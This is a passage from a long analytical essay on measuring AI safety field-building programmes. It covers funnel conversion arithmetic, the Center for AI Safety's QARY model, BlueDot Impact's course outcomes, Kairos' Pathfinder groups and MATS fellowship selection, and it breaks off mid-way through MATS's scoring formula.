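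A returning applicant's stage depends on how long someone tracks them. Suppose a fellowship rejects an applicant, who works as a software engineer for two years, then reapplies and gets in. A programme that checks after one year will record a drop-off, while one that waits three years will record a success. If nobody links the two applications, the records will show one person lost and one newcomer. Yet the applicant may have cared about the risks all along and become a much better engineer.

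Ross's claim that rejected applicants give up may well be true of many people, but a programme can't tell from its own admissions list. It would have to keep in touch with the people it turned down, including those who later applied elsewhere.

An activity rule is usually best for a headcount, because two people can apply it to the same records and get the same answer. A field-builder who wants to know whether graduates are ready for jobs would learn more from testing their skills. Defining one stage by belief and the next by activity makes the drop-off between them hard to interpret.

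### Ross's doubts about the picture

Ross doesn't think the pipeline is the best or most accurate way to think about people. They "aren't just dots", he writes, and field-builders should respect them and invest in them as human beings. He also worries that it might all seem "weird and cult-y". His answer is to be as open as possible about the purpose, which is to get more people working on a danger that he and other field-builders take seriously. He adds in a footnote that the usual path from high school to college, an internship and a job is also a pipeline, although people on it don't necessarily have to care about the work.

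He is also uneasy about ending the pipeline with a job. Jobs make the route easier to describe, but he fears that some readers will start to think getting one is the goal. This is partly why he explains how each role might reduce the risks. He recommends an essay by Matt Beard, a career advisor at 80,000 Hours.

In *Your Goal Isn't Really to Get a Job*, Beard describes ambitious young people who feel they have failed if they don't join an effective altruist organisation straight after college. He tells them to choose an important problem, get very good at the skills it needs, and make sure other people can see what they can do. A job is useful only for solving the problem, and getting one is arguably just the start.

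This is sound advice, but it is harder to follow without a job or a place on a programme. A law student who commented on the essay could read, study and practise writing, but was struggling to get the visible evidence of skill or interest that even internships seemed to require. Courses and fellowships can provide that evidence, so people have a practical reason to collect them even when they have little left to learn.

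Beard's advice can also lead people out of the pipeline. Ross notes that AI safety employers often ask for information security skills, which take years of practice to acquire. Most funnels would count someone who spent five years learning them at a bank as a drop-off, even if they were becoming much more useful to the field. The same funnels would count a classmate who took the first AI safety job on offer as a success, whether or not the work did any good.

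## The arithmetic of conversion rates

Once a field-builder has settled the rules for each stage, predicting how many people reach the end takes only multiplication. If N people enter the funnel and the conversion rates at successive stages are r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₖ, then

people reaching the end = N × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Suppose 10,000 people are aware of AI safety. Of these, 10% take an introductory course (1,000 people), 20% of the course-takers enter a fellowship (200), and 50% of the fellows get a job in the field (100). These numbers and the costs below are hypothetical.

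Because the rates multiply, a 10% relative improvement has the same effect at any stage. Raising the first rate from 10% to 11%, the second from 20% to 22%, or the third from 50% to 55% gives 110 hires instead of 100. So does finding another 1,000 people at the top, if they are as interested as the first 10,000. The effect doesn't depend on how many people drop out at a stage. This funnel loses 9,000 people before the course and 100 after the fellowship, but a 10% improvement adds ten hires in both places.

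The instinct to fix the biggest leak is still partly right. One extra percentage point adds ten hires at the first stage, five at the second and only two at the last, because a point is a larger relative improvement when the rate is low. A low rate also has more room to rise. The first rate could in principle go up tenfold, while the last can at most double. But a percentage point may cost far more at one stage than at another, and many of the 9,000 presumably heard about AI safety once and have no wish to work on it. A funder therefore needs to know what an extra hire costs at each stage.

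### Two ways to spend $200,000

Suppose $200,000 of advertising would raise the share of people who take the course from 10% to 12%. That gives 1,200 course-takers, 240 fellows and 120 hires, so the 20 extra hires cost $10,000 each. If spending the same sum on career advice for fellows raised the share who are hired from 50% to 55%, it would add ten hires at $20,000 each.

Advertising adds more hires here because it produced a 20% relative improvement and the advice produced only 10%. If the advice had raised the last rate to 60%, the two would have added the same number of hires, even though the drop-off before the course would still have been much larger. Paying for both gives 132 hires, which is 32 extra rather than the 30 from adding the separate gains, because the advice now reaches more fellows.

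The calculation assumes that the 200 people who took the course because of the advertising do as well afterwards as the original 1,000. Among the original group, 10% eventually get jobs (20% × 50%), which is the average rate. The funder needs the marginal rate, the share of the *additional* people who get jobs. People who sign up without prompting are probably keener than people who needed an advertisement, so the marginal rate may well be lower.

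If the extra course-takers are half as likely to end up in a job, 5% of them do, which makes ten hires at $20,000 each, the same cost per hire as the career advice. If they are instead half as likely to get through *each* of the two later stages, only 10% enter a fellowship and 25% of those get jobs. That makes five hires at $40,000 each, twice the cost per hire of the career advice.

The problem would barely show in the average rate. In the case where the options tie, 110 of 1,200 course-takers get jobs, or 9.2% instead of 10%. A course provider might put that down to an ordinary bad year, although each hire from the new spending cost twice as much as expected. To see the difference, the provider would have to track the people who came through the advertising separately, perhaps with their own sign-up link. This group could also do better than average if, for example, the advertisement was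 aimed at experienced security engineers, who might be more employable than the usual applicants.

### Limited places

The product formula also assumes that every stage has room for everyone who qualifies. If stage i has a capacity of Cᵢ, the number of people in it is

xᵢ = the smaller of Cᵢ and rᵢ × xᵢ₋₁

where xᵢ₋₁ is the number in the stage before.

Suppose there are only 60 jobs. The original funnel produces 100 people whom employers would be happy to hire, but only 60 of them get jobs. Advertising the course would raise the number of candidates to 120, and career advice for fellows would raise it to 110, but employers would still hire 60. If jobs are plentiful but the fellowship is capped at 200 places, advertising the course would add no hires, while career advice would still add ten.

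| Assumption | Extra hires from advertising the course | Extra hires from advising fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room for everyone, and newcomers do as well as the average | 20 ($10,000 each) | 10 ($20,000 each) |
| Newcomers are half as likely to get a job | 10 ($20,000 each) | 10 ($20,000 each) |
| Only 200 fellowship places | 0 | 10 ($20,000 each) |
| Only 60 jobs | 0 | 0 |

A cap on jobs also distorts the measured rates. With 60 jobs, 30% of the 200 fellows find work. After the advertising campaign there are 240 fellows but still 60 jobs, so the rate falls to 25%, even though the fellows are just as good as before.

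Whether jobs, mentors or fellowship places run out first is an empirical question. A cap on jobs need not be permanent, since some fellows may found organisations and hire others. Even if the number of jobs is fixed, employers who choose 60 people from 120 might hire slightly better staff than employers who choose 60 from 100, and a head count would not show the difference.

### Snapshots and cohorts

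Measuring a conversion rate means following one group of people, or cohort, over time. Dividing this year's hires by this year's course-takers instead gives a snapshot, which can be badly wrong if the programme is growing.

Suppose 10% of every course cohort gets a job, exactly two years after the course, and enrolment doubles each year. If 1,000 people take the course this year, 250 took it two years ago, and 25 of those start jobs now. The snapshot rate is 25 out of 1,000, or 2.5%. In general, if enrolment grows by a factor g each year and people take T years to reach the job,

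snapshot rate = true rate ÷ gᵀ

A snapshot overstates the conversion rate of a shrinking programme. If enrolment halves each year and is now 1,000, then 4,000 people took the course two years ago. If 400 of them start jobs now, the snapshot rate is 40%. The shrinking course looks sixteen times as good as the growing one, though their graduates do equally well.

Counting the people in each stage on a given day creates another problem, because people stay in some stages much longer than in others. When numbers are steady, the number of people in a stage equals the number who enter each year times the average number of years they stay. In the hypothetical, if 200 people a year each spend three months in a fellowship, there are 50 fellows at any one time. If 100 people a year start jobs and stay for five years on average, there are 500 workers. The count would therefore include ten times as many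 workers as fellows, and the funnel would appear to widen.

The same formula includes how long people stay, which a funnel ending in a job leaves out. If people stayed for five and a half years instead of five, the workforce would rise from 500 to 550. Keeping people 10% longer therefore increases the eventual workforce as much as a 10% improvement in recruitment.

A cohort's rate also needs a time limit. Suppose that 60 of the 200 fellows have jobs after six months, 90 after a year and 100 after two years. The fellowship could truthfully report 30%, 45% or 50%. Pooling cohorts of different ages makes the rate harder to interpret. If one class of 200 finished two years ago and another with the same pattern finished six months ago, 160 of the 400 have jobs, but that 40% combines a two-year rate of 50% with a six-month rate of 30%. A fast-growing programme has many recent graduates, so a pooled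 rate tends to make it look worse than an older programme of the same quality.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles of people from nine AI safety fellowships, some of whom were still taking part. It leaves open how many alumni still work in AI safety one, two or three years after finishing. Answering that would require sorting the profiles by when each person finished.

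Missing survey replies can affect a conversion rate as much as timing does. Arb Research, a research consultancy, estimated how many participants became AI safety researchers because of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on research projects. If none of the people who ignored the survey had been converted, the rate was 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research preferred an estimate of 7.9%, and gave a 70% chance that a future camp run in the same way would convert 5–10%. For the same camp budget, the cost per new researcher is about five times as high at 1.6% as at 7.9%.

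### People who use several programmes

In the hypothetical, the course and the fellowship can each report the same 100 hires. Double counting gets worse when people repeat a stage. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship, and that almost a third of the fellows at ERA and Talos Network, two of the nine programmes, had done another fellowship before or after.

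One person who commented on Arb Research's assessment started at AI Safety Camp, took the course that began in Cambridge at the same time, attended two rounds of MATS, and had since done about a year of independent research. Three programmes could reasonably count this person as an alum working in the field, and MATS could count them twice.

A shared list of names would correct the head count, but dividing the credit is harder because several programmes may each have been necessary. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* considers four organisations that are all needed to produce some benefit x. Each has an impact of x, because the benefit would have been lost without it. Adding up their impacts therefore gives 4x, although together they produce only x.

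Setting any one rate in the funnel formula to zero also makes the output zero, so one could credit each stage with all 100 hires.

This can lead funders to pay more for a hire than the hire is worth to them. Suppose a hire is worth $50,000, the course costs $30,000 per eventual hire and the fellowship costs $40,000. A funder who assumes one program will run anyway will think the other is worth funding, but together they cost $70,000 for a benefit of $50,000. If the course will in fact run anyway, funding the fellowship is sensible. But a funder that pays for both should compare the total cost with the total benefit.

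### Delay and unequal value

Two programmes can produce the same number of hires at very different speeds. Advertising an introductory course might add 20 people to the workforce after three years, while advice for fellows might add ten after six months. Suppose that each year of delay reduces a hire's value by 20%. The 20 later hires are then worth as much as 10.2 immediate ones (20 × 0.8³) and the ten earlier hires as much as 8.9 (10 × 0.8^0.5), so advertising is slightly better. If each year of delay reduces a hire's value by 30%, the figures become 6.9 and 8.4, and the advice is better. The two are equal at a rate of about 24%, and the right rate probably can't be known that precisely.

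Hires also differ in how much they contribute. Suppose that ten of the 100 hires contribute 5.5 units each and the other 90 contribute half a unit each, for a total of 100. Losing half of the top ten would reduce the head count by 5% and the total contribution by 27.5%, while losing half of the other 90 would reduce the head count by 45% and the total contribution by only 22.5%.

A low conversion rate therefore doesn't show whether a stage is keeping the people who will contribute most or turning some of them away. If field-builders multiply the number of hires by an average value per hire, they may misjudge the benefit of expanding a programme, because the extra people it admits may contribute more or less than the people it already had.

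### The Center for AI Safety's model

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building non-profit, published a model intended to account for roles, ability, delay and value at once. CAIS's introduction to the model, *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs*, measures output in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

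Other kinds of work count for more or less than this standard. In its companion analysis of programmes for professionals, CAIS values an hour from a professor at ten times an hour from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a doctoral student at a tenth. After graduation, the average doctoral student counts for about 0.67 of a scientist, because some of them become scientists or professors. For each participant, the model calculates

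QARYs = role × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × discount for delay × chance of staying in AI)

It does this twice, with and without the programme, and counts the difference as the benefit. This is better than counting alumni because it excludes research that people would have done anyway, but the result is only as accurate as the guess about what they would have done.

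In a simple example from CAIS, a $100,000 programme raises the relevance of 100 researchers' work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years, while every other factor stays at 1. Each participant adds 0.6 QARYs, so the programme adds 60, or 600 per million dollars. The result comes from applying a tiny change to 100 people over 60 years.

The table gives the main estimates from 2023. They depend on the costs, programmes and opinions of that time, so they shouldn't guide a choice between programmes in 2026. NeurIPS is a large machine learning conference, and trojans are harmful behaviours hidden inside a model.

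| Programme | Cost | Added QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a course on machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
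| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: one talented scientist working on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

On these figures, a conference social was about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist to do safety research, mainly because it cost about $15 per participant, compared with about $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize competition. Professors also made up a large share of the people at the social and the workshop, and each one counted as ten scientists.

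A commenter on CAIS's analysis was surprised to find that the code credited the social with about half a QARY per attendee. The gain seemed to come from a 25% rise in the relevance of attendees' research, from 0.206 to 0.257. The attendance estimate was meant to include anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. Half a year's worth of research is a lot to expect from the average attendee, though an unusually good conversation could change someone's research.

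CAIS got its relevance figures by asking people who ran the programmes which topics participants worked on and how the programme might have changed this. It then applied its own view of how much each topic mattered, and adjusted the answers for consistency. In a footnote, CAIS concedes that this wasn't a robust method for such an important input, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

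The result is extremely sensitive to these judgements. CAIS says that two plausible views of relevance could lead to estimates more than a thousand times apart. One example is a hypothetical prize competition that matches the Trojan Detection Challenge but offers $15,000 less in awards and covers a topic that CAIS rated 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, compared with 10 times for trojans. Its estimated benefit is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. If a mistaken rating affected all the programmes equally, their ranking would not change, but there is no reason to expect that when they lead people to different topics.

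The other influential assumption is how the value of research changes over time. CAIS treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today, and considers 30% plausible. It reasons that new research topics often grow exponentially, so someone who joins early can influence a field while it is still small. An undergraduate with two years left would finish a doctorate in roughly eight years. At the 20% rate, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done then. Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced AI systems and better concepts. If research becomes 20% *more* valuable each year, a year of research today is worth only 0.23 of a year in eight years' time.

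These two views differ by a factor of about 26 in how much they value that future research, and this difference largely decides whether a funder should prefer students or professionals. At very low discount rates, which strongly favour future research, the undergraduate stipends rank above every other programme, including the social. The ranking of the professional programmes among themselves doesn't change, since they all affect research that starts immediately.

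The model avoids some of the errors described above and makes others. It counts a researcher only once if they attend the workshop and also submit a paper to it. It also lets the number of participants rise more slowly as a programme's budget grows, and CAIS points out that a social would not scale as well as a workshop. Spending $1 million on socials wouldn't produce 29,000 QARYs, so the last column of the table should be read as an average rate, not a marginal one. But the analysis of professional programmes assumes that extra participants are always as able as the existing ones.

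CAIS also warns that the model ignores interactions between programmes and threshold effects. A student who joins a university group and later attends the workshop could contribute to both estimates, so adding them together is unsafe. The chance that a doctoral student becomes a scientist is also an input, so if a programme trained twice as many students, the model would predict twice as many scientists, whether or not anyone had created jobs for them.

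QARYs leave out most people who aren't researchers. CAIS acknowledges that the model gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and the same goes for generalists. A course that sent half its graduates into policy would score lower than one that sent them all into research, however much the policy work achieved.

CAIS called the analysis a starting point for discussion and didn't fully endorse the numbers. Its estimates for students would still be hard to check. On the model's timing, an undergraduate who joined a student programme in 2023 might finish a doctorate in about 2031, so most of the research credited to these programmes hasn't happened yet.

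## University groups and introductory courses

One introductory course is already old enough for its organisers to have looked up where the participants went.

An introductory course gives newcomers something to read each week and a small group to discuss it with. BlueDot Impact's courses are free and online, with two to three hours of reading a week and a video call for each group, led by a facilitator. By 2024 many of the calls included structured exercises, such as having participants teach each other part of the material. Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that participants found the discussions useful for understanding the readings, meeting people and making themselves do the reading.

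Anyone could read a course's articles alone, but when BlueDot Impact launched, its founders argued that people are more likely to move into a new field if they study it with others over a sustained period and look at the possible careers together.

Student groups do much the same thing on campus, sometimes with the same readings. Landes (2026) tells groups in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that they can mostly use BlueDot's curricula without asking. Groups also hold talks, hackathons and one-to-one conversations, and members can keep coming for years. Kuhan Jeyapragasan explained in *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)* that when he helped start an alignment group at MIT, he emailed all the students, gave presentations, met people individually and copied much of the programme from Harvard's group.

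Organisers also use this stage to find people. BlueDot Impact's course page, *Technical AI Safety*, advertises "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff look for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and the people who run fellowships, and give some of them small grants. A course can therefore add to the field by persuading or teaching someone who would otherwise have done something else, or by drawing attention to someone who was already suitable. A list of alumni with jobs doesn't show which of these the course did.

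### The 2022 course, two years later

In 2022, EA Cambridge ran another round of its alignment course. It received 450 applications, accepted 342 people, and spent roughly £440 per student. BlueDot Impact later looked for the 342 on LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and sent out a survey in January 2024. From the original applications, it estimated that 18 of them were working on AI safety when they were accepted. By 2024, 123 were doing so more or less full-time.

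BlueDot splits the increase of 105 into two groups. Twenty people had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, either because they planned something else or had no plan. The other 85 already wanted to work in the field and had a tentative idea of how to get in. BlueDot thinks the course helped these 85 find good roles sooner and do better work in them.

The last column of the table is the total cost of the course divided by the number of people in each row. The total is about £150,000 if each of the 342 participants cost £440.

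| Who counts | People | Share of 342 | Course cost per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone offered a place | 342 | 100% | £440 |
| Working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| The increase since the start of the course | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Would not be in the field otherwise, in BlueDot's judgement | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

BlueDot's headline figure is 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%. That discrepancy matters much less than the gap between 36% and the 6% in the last row. The people in that row are counterfactual entrants, who work in the field but would not have done so without the course. They make up about a sixth of the alumni in the headline figure.

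Even the figure of 20 is a little uncertain. BlueDot says in the body of its report that it believes "most of the 20" would be working elsewhere without the course, but it counts all of them in the conclusion. If "most" means 15, the share falls to 4% and the cost rises to about £10,000 per person.

BlueDot identified these people by comparing their plans from January 2022 with what they did next and with their survey answers. This is a reasonable first attempt, but it could overcount, because someone with no career plan in January 2022 might have become interested in AI safety anyway after ChatGPT came out that November, especially since they had already applied for a course on it. It could also undercount, because some of the 85 might have given up their tentative plans without the course.

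Helping the other 85 find work sooner also has value, but BlueDot doesn't estimate how much sooner they found it. If the 20 counterfactual entrants each stay in the field for five years, they contribute 100 years of work. Starting the other 85 six months earlier on average would add about 42 years, and starting them one month earlier would add about seven. Crediting the course with this effect requires at least a rough estimate of the time gained.

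A more awkward problem than rounding is that the denominator is the number of people who received offers, and in 2022 the organisers mostly didn't know who attended the sessions or did the reading. Some of the 123 "graduates" may have come to a few sessions and stopped. Counting everyone who received an offer is a good way to judge a course, since it includes the people who quit. But it makes it harder to argue that the discussions and readings caused a particular career, because BlueDot can't say which of the 123 took part in them.

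BlueDot doesn't break down the £440 either. Two organisers spent two weeks on applications and one person spent three months on logistics, but it isn't clear whether the figure includes their salaries or any pay for facilitators. It presumably leaves out participants' time, and it can't include the bootcamps and fellowships that some of them went on to, which cost far more per head. The £7,500 is therefore the cost of only one step in a counterfactual entrant's career.

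All of this describes a course that BlueDot no longer runs. In 2022 the curriculum was a fixed list of readings with a few open-ended questions, and the organisers were messaging acquaintances at the last minute to find enough facilitators. BlueDot expects better results now because it thinks its newer courses are better and there are more jobs for graduates. That may be right, but the applicants have changed as well. People who applied for an alignment course in January 2022 had found the subject before most of the public had heard of it. Someone who signs up after seeing AI in the news every day is probably less likely to make a career of it.

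### What the 2024 courses recorded

By 2024 BlueDot was tracking attendance and grading participants' projects. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) used these records to ask whether BlueDot was admitting the right people.

Staff had rated each application from "strong no" to "strong yes". Facilitators later singled out 11% of the "strong yes" participants as especially promising, compared with 5% of the others. But the ratings barely predicted who would do the work. About 14% of the "strong yes" group submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others, and 28% missed at most one session, compared with 30% of the others. Jones suggests that the best applicants were keener but also busier, and that the two effects cancelled out.

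He is also somewhat reassured that only 20% of the "strong participants" had received a "neutral" rating, compared with 25% of the whole course. This comparison is partly circular. A "strong yes" application was one way to qualify as a strong participant, so people with neutral ratings were bound to be scarcer in that group.

Career stage was more informative. Professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average and undergraduates 5.9. Excluding people who accepted a place but never attended, the averages were 8.5 and 7.6, which implies that about 11% of professionals and 22% of undergraduates never attended. These absences explain roughly half of the gap between the two groups. High-school students attended the fewest sessions, averaging 4.5, even though BlueDot had tried to select them for commitment.

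The ranking was different for projects. Doctoral students were the most likely to produce a high-quality one (27%), while postdocs and professors were the least likely (6%). Some participants in senior jobs told BlueDot that they skipped the project because they were already doing similar work, and one participant in national security did a project but couldn't share it. The 6% figure therefore doesn't show that professors are poor recruits, since a project is a bad test of people who already have the job, though a decent one for students with spare time.

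In the next course, in June 2024, half of the participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in a round in February 2023. BlueDot had started keeping people in the same group for the project phase and giving them templates and weekly goals. Jones thinks this helped but isn't sure. The share of participants with a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%, but BlueDot had also changed how it recruited the judges, so the quality ratings may not be strictly comparable. Attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, perhaps because the course was a week longer.

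Finishing a project still leaves people far from getting a job. Jones thought the course taught the subject very well but did only an "okay" job of motivating people and building skills such as critical thinking and clear writing. Hiring managers often told BlueDot that applicants lacked those skills, which more reading would not necessarily have taught them.

### Recruiting the next participant

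The March records also bear on the difference between average and marginal participants. Someone else had recommended the course to about 60% of the people BlueDot accepted. People who found it through a search engine dropped out least (7%, against an average of 17%). Those who came through LinkedIn advertisements had the lowest acceptance rate (14%) and the highest drop-out rate (33%), and none of them produced a high-quality project or earned a facilitator's recommendation. The numbers were small, but the pattern is consistent with advertising mostly reaching people who are less interested to begin with.

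A recruitment source with a low acceptance rate can still bring in committed participants. BlueDot accepted only 15% of applicants who had heard of it from the YouTube channel Rational Animations, but those it accepted were unusually likely to attend nearly every session, and only 9% dropped out.

BlueDot tried several advertising platforms for the June course. Reddit was the cheapest per click, at 17p, but by far the most expensive per application, at £1,575, because it took roughly 9,000 clicks to get one application. On LinkedIn, a click cost £1.67, an application £76 and an accepted application £228. Choosing a platform by cost per click would therefore have favoured Reddit. Even on LinkedIn, recruiting one accepted applicant cost about half of what the whole 2022 course had cost per student, before anyone had attended a session.

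### The 25% claim

BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024, and a total of more than 10,000 by 2026. BlueDot's current headline result is that 25% of graduates find impactful roles within six months. If that measures the same thing as the 2022 figures, it is a much faster rate than for the 2022 course, where the increase in people working on AI safety after two years equalled 31% of those offered places.

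But BlueDot Impact doesn't define "impactful role" or "graduate" alongside the claim, and its courses now include biosecurity. The definition of a graduate could easily change the result. If only the 67% still attending in session eight of the June 2024 course counted as graduates, a 25% success rate among graduates would be about 17% of those who started.

Other figures don't settle it. Catalyze Impact's event listing, *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, mentions about 1,000 graduates in high-impact jobs out of more than 5,000 people trained, or about 20%. 80,000 Hours gives almost the same number with jobs but more than 7,000 people reached, so the two counts may have been updated at different times. BlueDot's follow-up of the 2022 course is still much more useful than the newer claim because it shows how BlueDot got its numbers. Neither has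 a comparison group, which *Do AI safety talent programmes work* looked for in 17 programmes and found in none.

### Pathfinder and the student groups

University groups used to get much of their money from Open Philanthropy. In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its programme for AI safety groups and handed most of the funding over to Kairos. It still considered the groups extremely valuable, but thought organisers needed more active support than it had given them.

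Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* describes the replacement, which combines this funding with Kairos' existing mentorship scheme. That scheme had supported organisers at more than 35 universities by pairing each organiser with an experienced mentor for a few weeks before the semester. According to Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, organisers can spend their budget on expenses such as computing power, visiting speakers and pizza, and graduate students can apply for a stipend.

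The autumn 2025 round had 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos. The programme started with 15 organisers and, since that round, has passed 100 a semester. These figures show that Kairos can find and support organisers, but not how many students attended the groups or what those students did afterwards.

The best available figure on careers comes from a quick review by Kairos, which found around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each person by hand. Kairos calls the count conservative, partly because it set a fairly high bar for which employers qualified. It also thinks it was the main influence on a large fraction of the 80, since many had no contact with other AI safety programmes.

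The 80 come from all of Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, which expects to take well over 500 people in its latest round alone. Kairos gives no separate figure for Pathfinder and no total number of participants from which to calculate a rate. The review also started from Kairos's own records, which probably list group organisers but not the students who attended meetings. If so, it missed most of the people the groups exist to recruit, and the true number could be much higher.

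There seem to be no public conversion rates for individual groups and no count of groups that have closed. The autumn 2025 round had 65 organisers from 51 universities, so most groups had only one organiser on the programme, and student organisers leave when they graduate. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, one group's organisers think they should have required a project in their programme from the start, instead of asking busy students for extra time midway through, and report that their successors plan to improve on this. A funder comparing two groups would want to know how often such handovers work.

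The figures that individual groups publish tend to cover only one step of the funnel. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* reports that organisers at Georgia Tech ran an AI safety track at a large student hackathon, and that about half of the people who submitted an entry went on to join the group's introductory programme or become engaged members. That is a high rate, but these students had already chosen the safety track and finished an entry.

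Testimonials are even harder to use. An organiser at Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, says on the website for Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* that he believes his group wouldn't exist without the programme, and that if it did, it would have about a fifth of the impact. He is well placed to know whether he would have started the group, but the figure of a fifth is a guess, and Kairos chose which organisers to quote.

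Kairos also reports that its most promising participants (for Pathfinder, roughly the top 30%) now take about five to nine months to start having an impact, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. This may be true, but a fast-growing programme will tend to see quick results even if nothing has changed, because most of its participants joined recently, and the only recent participants who can already have jobs are those who found them quickly. To rule this out, Kairos would need to compare rounds after the same amount of time.

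Faster careers could also be a problem for the groups. An organiser who leaves university for a job is a success for Kairos, but somebody else then has to run the group.

### Scale, and who gets reached

One argument for university groups is that they are cheap to copy. MIT's organisers borrowed Harvard's programme, BlueDot offers its curriculum for free, and Kairos expanded Pathfinder with a very small staff. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Bergal's team also named groups more often than any other influence. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative estimates that, even among the top 30 American universities, about 200,000 students are at universities without a group.

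Most of those students would never come to a meeting, so 200,000 is a poor estimate of how many recruits the field is missing. The initiative thinks founders are the scarce resource. A founder has to speak in public and become known as "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, and the students best suited to this are often busy with other ambitious projects. The initiative plans to look for such students, advise them, and take over some of the organising at first. This might well work, but it means each new group takes more effort than just copying a reading list.

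Online courses have handled the same kind of shortage more easily. BlueDot replaced its last-minute volunteers with trained facilitators who each lead five to ten courses, and it automated most of the administration. Running a course's logistics now takes about a fifth of one person's time. On the evidence so far, courses look like the more scalable way into the field, although groups offer friends who will still be around next term, which is harder to scale.

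The main objection to university groups is that they reach students, while the field is short of experienced people. In 2023, Jeyapragasan, who had built groups at two universities, wondered whether field-builders should do less to introduce people to the issue and more to help those already worried, as AI became a mainstream concern. That could mean more work with mid- or late-career people. Attendance records from BlueDot's March 2024 course also support focusing on more experienced people, and Jones planned to keep favouring professionals over undergraduates.

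Kairos replies that supporting young people now produces results within months. That answers the worry that students will enter the field too late, but a student who gets a job in nine months will still start it without having managed anyone.

The objection is weaker against groups that recruit beyond undergraduates. Doctoral students, who are also on campus, produced the best projects on BlueDot's course. A physics professor became a regular at one group after coming to learn about reducing bias in her research, according to an account posted with *AI Safety University Organizing*, a collection of rough early opinions from organisers at 13 groups. Nobody seems to know how common such members are. Groups could easily find out by recording each newcomer's career stage at the first meeting and asking a year or two later what they are doing.

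## Fellowships: who gets in and where they go

Fellowships keep better records than student groups. They choose among applicants, so they know who wanted to take part, and some have tried to find out what their former fellows do now. But most of the detailed evidence comes from MATS and one dataset of LinkedIn profiles.

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek estimates that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026. The acceptance rates come from her then-unpublished research, and she gives no source for the number of graduates. She also found 15 to 20 governance fellowships, and guesses that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year.

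The estimate of 2,000 graduations is very large for a field that probably has only a few thousand workers. It presumably includes part-time programmes, because MATS, a large full-time fellowship, takes only about 120 people at a time, or about 360 a year with the three annual cohorts it moved to in 2026. Two thousand graduations would also add fewer than 2,000 workers, because some people complete more than one fellowship and others go back to a degree.

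Żurek points out that an acceptance rate below 3% makes a programme more competitive than an Ivy League university. But a low rate partly reflects how easy it is to apply. MATS says its general application takes an hour or two, and yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recommends polishing the answers because most fellowships ask similar questions. If someone sends ten applications, each with an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one offer is 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). In practice the outcomes aren't independent, because different programmes will often reject an applicant for the same weakness.

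People who applied to more projects at SPAR, the remote mentoring scheme, were more likely to get in. SPAR reports that in autumn 2025 it accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects, 20% of those who applied to three to five, and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of the difference may be because keener people sent more applications.

A programme could reject 97% of its applicants and still have places for more good ones. According to Żurek, many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. In governance, she thinks this might be because too few applicants meet the basic requirements.

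### One round at MATS

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) is the most detailed account of a selection process. It analyzes applications to MATS, concentrating on the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, and reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications, or 5.7%. The analysis is unsigned, but its totals fit what MATS says elsewhere. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives a cohort of 120 fellows with 100 mentors, and MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them.

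Applications opened in mid-December and decisions went out between mid-March and early April. In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then screened out the fewer than 10% who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

At the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications against a set of criteria. This was unusual, because Żurek found that people who run fellowships are mostly very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except to reject obvious mismatches. For the empirical track, which drew the most applicants, the grades fed into a composite score:

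composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

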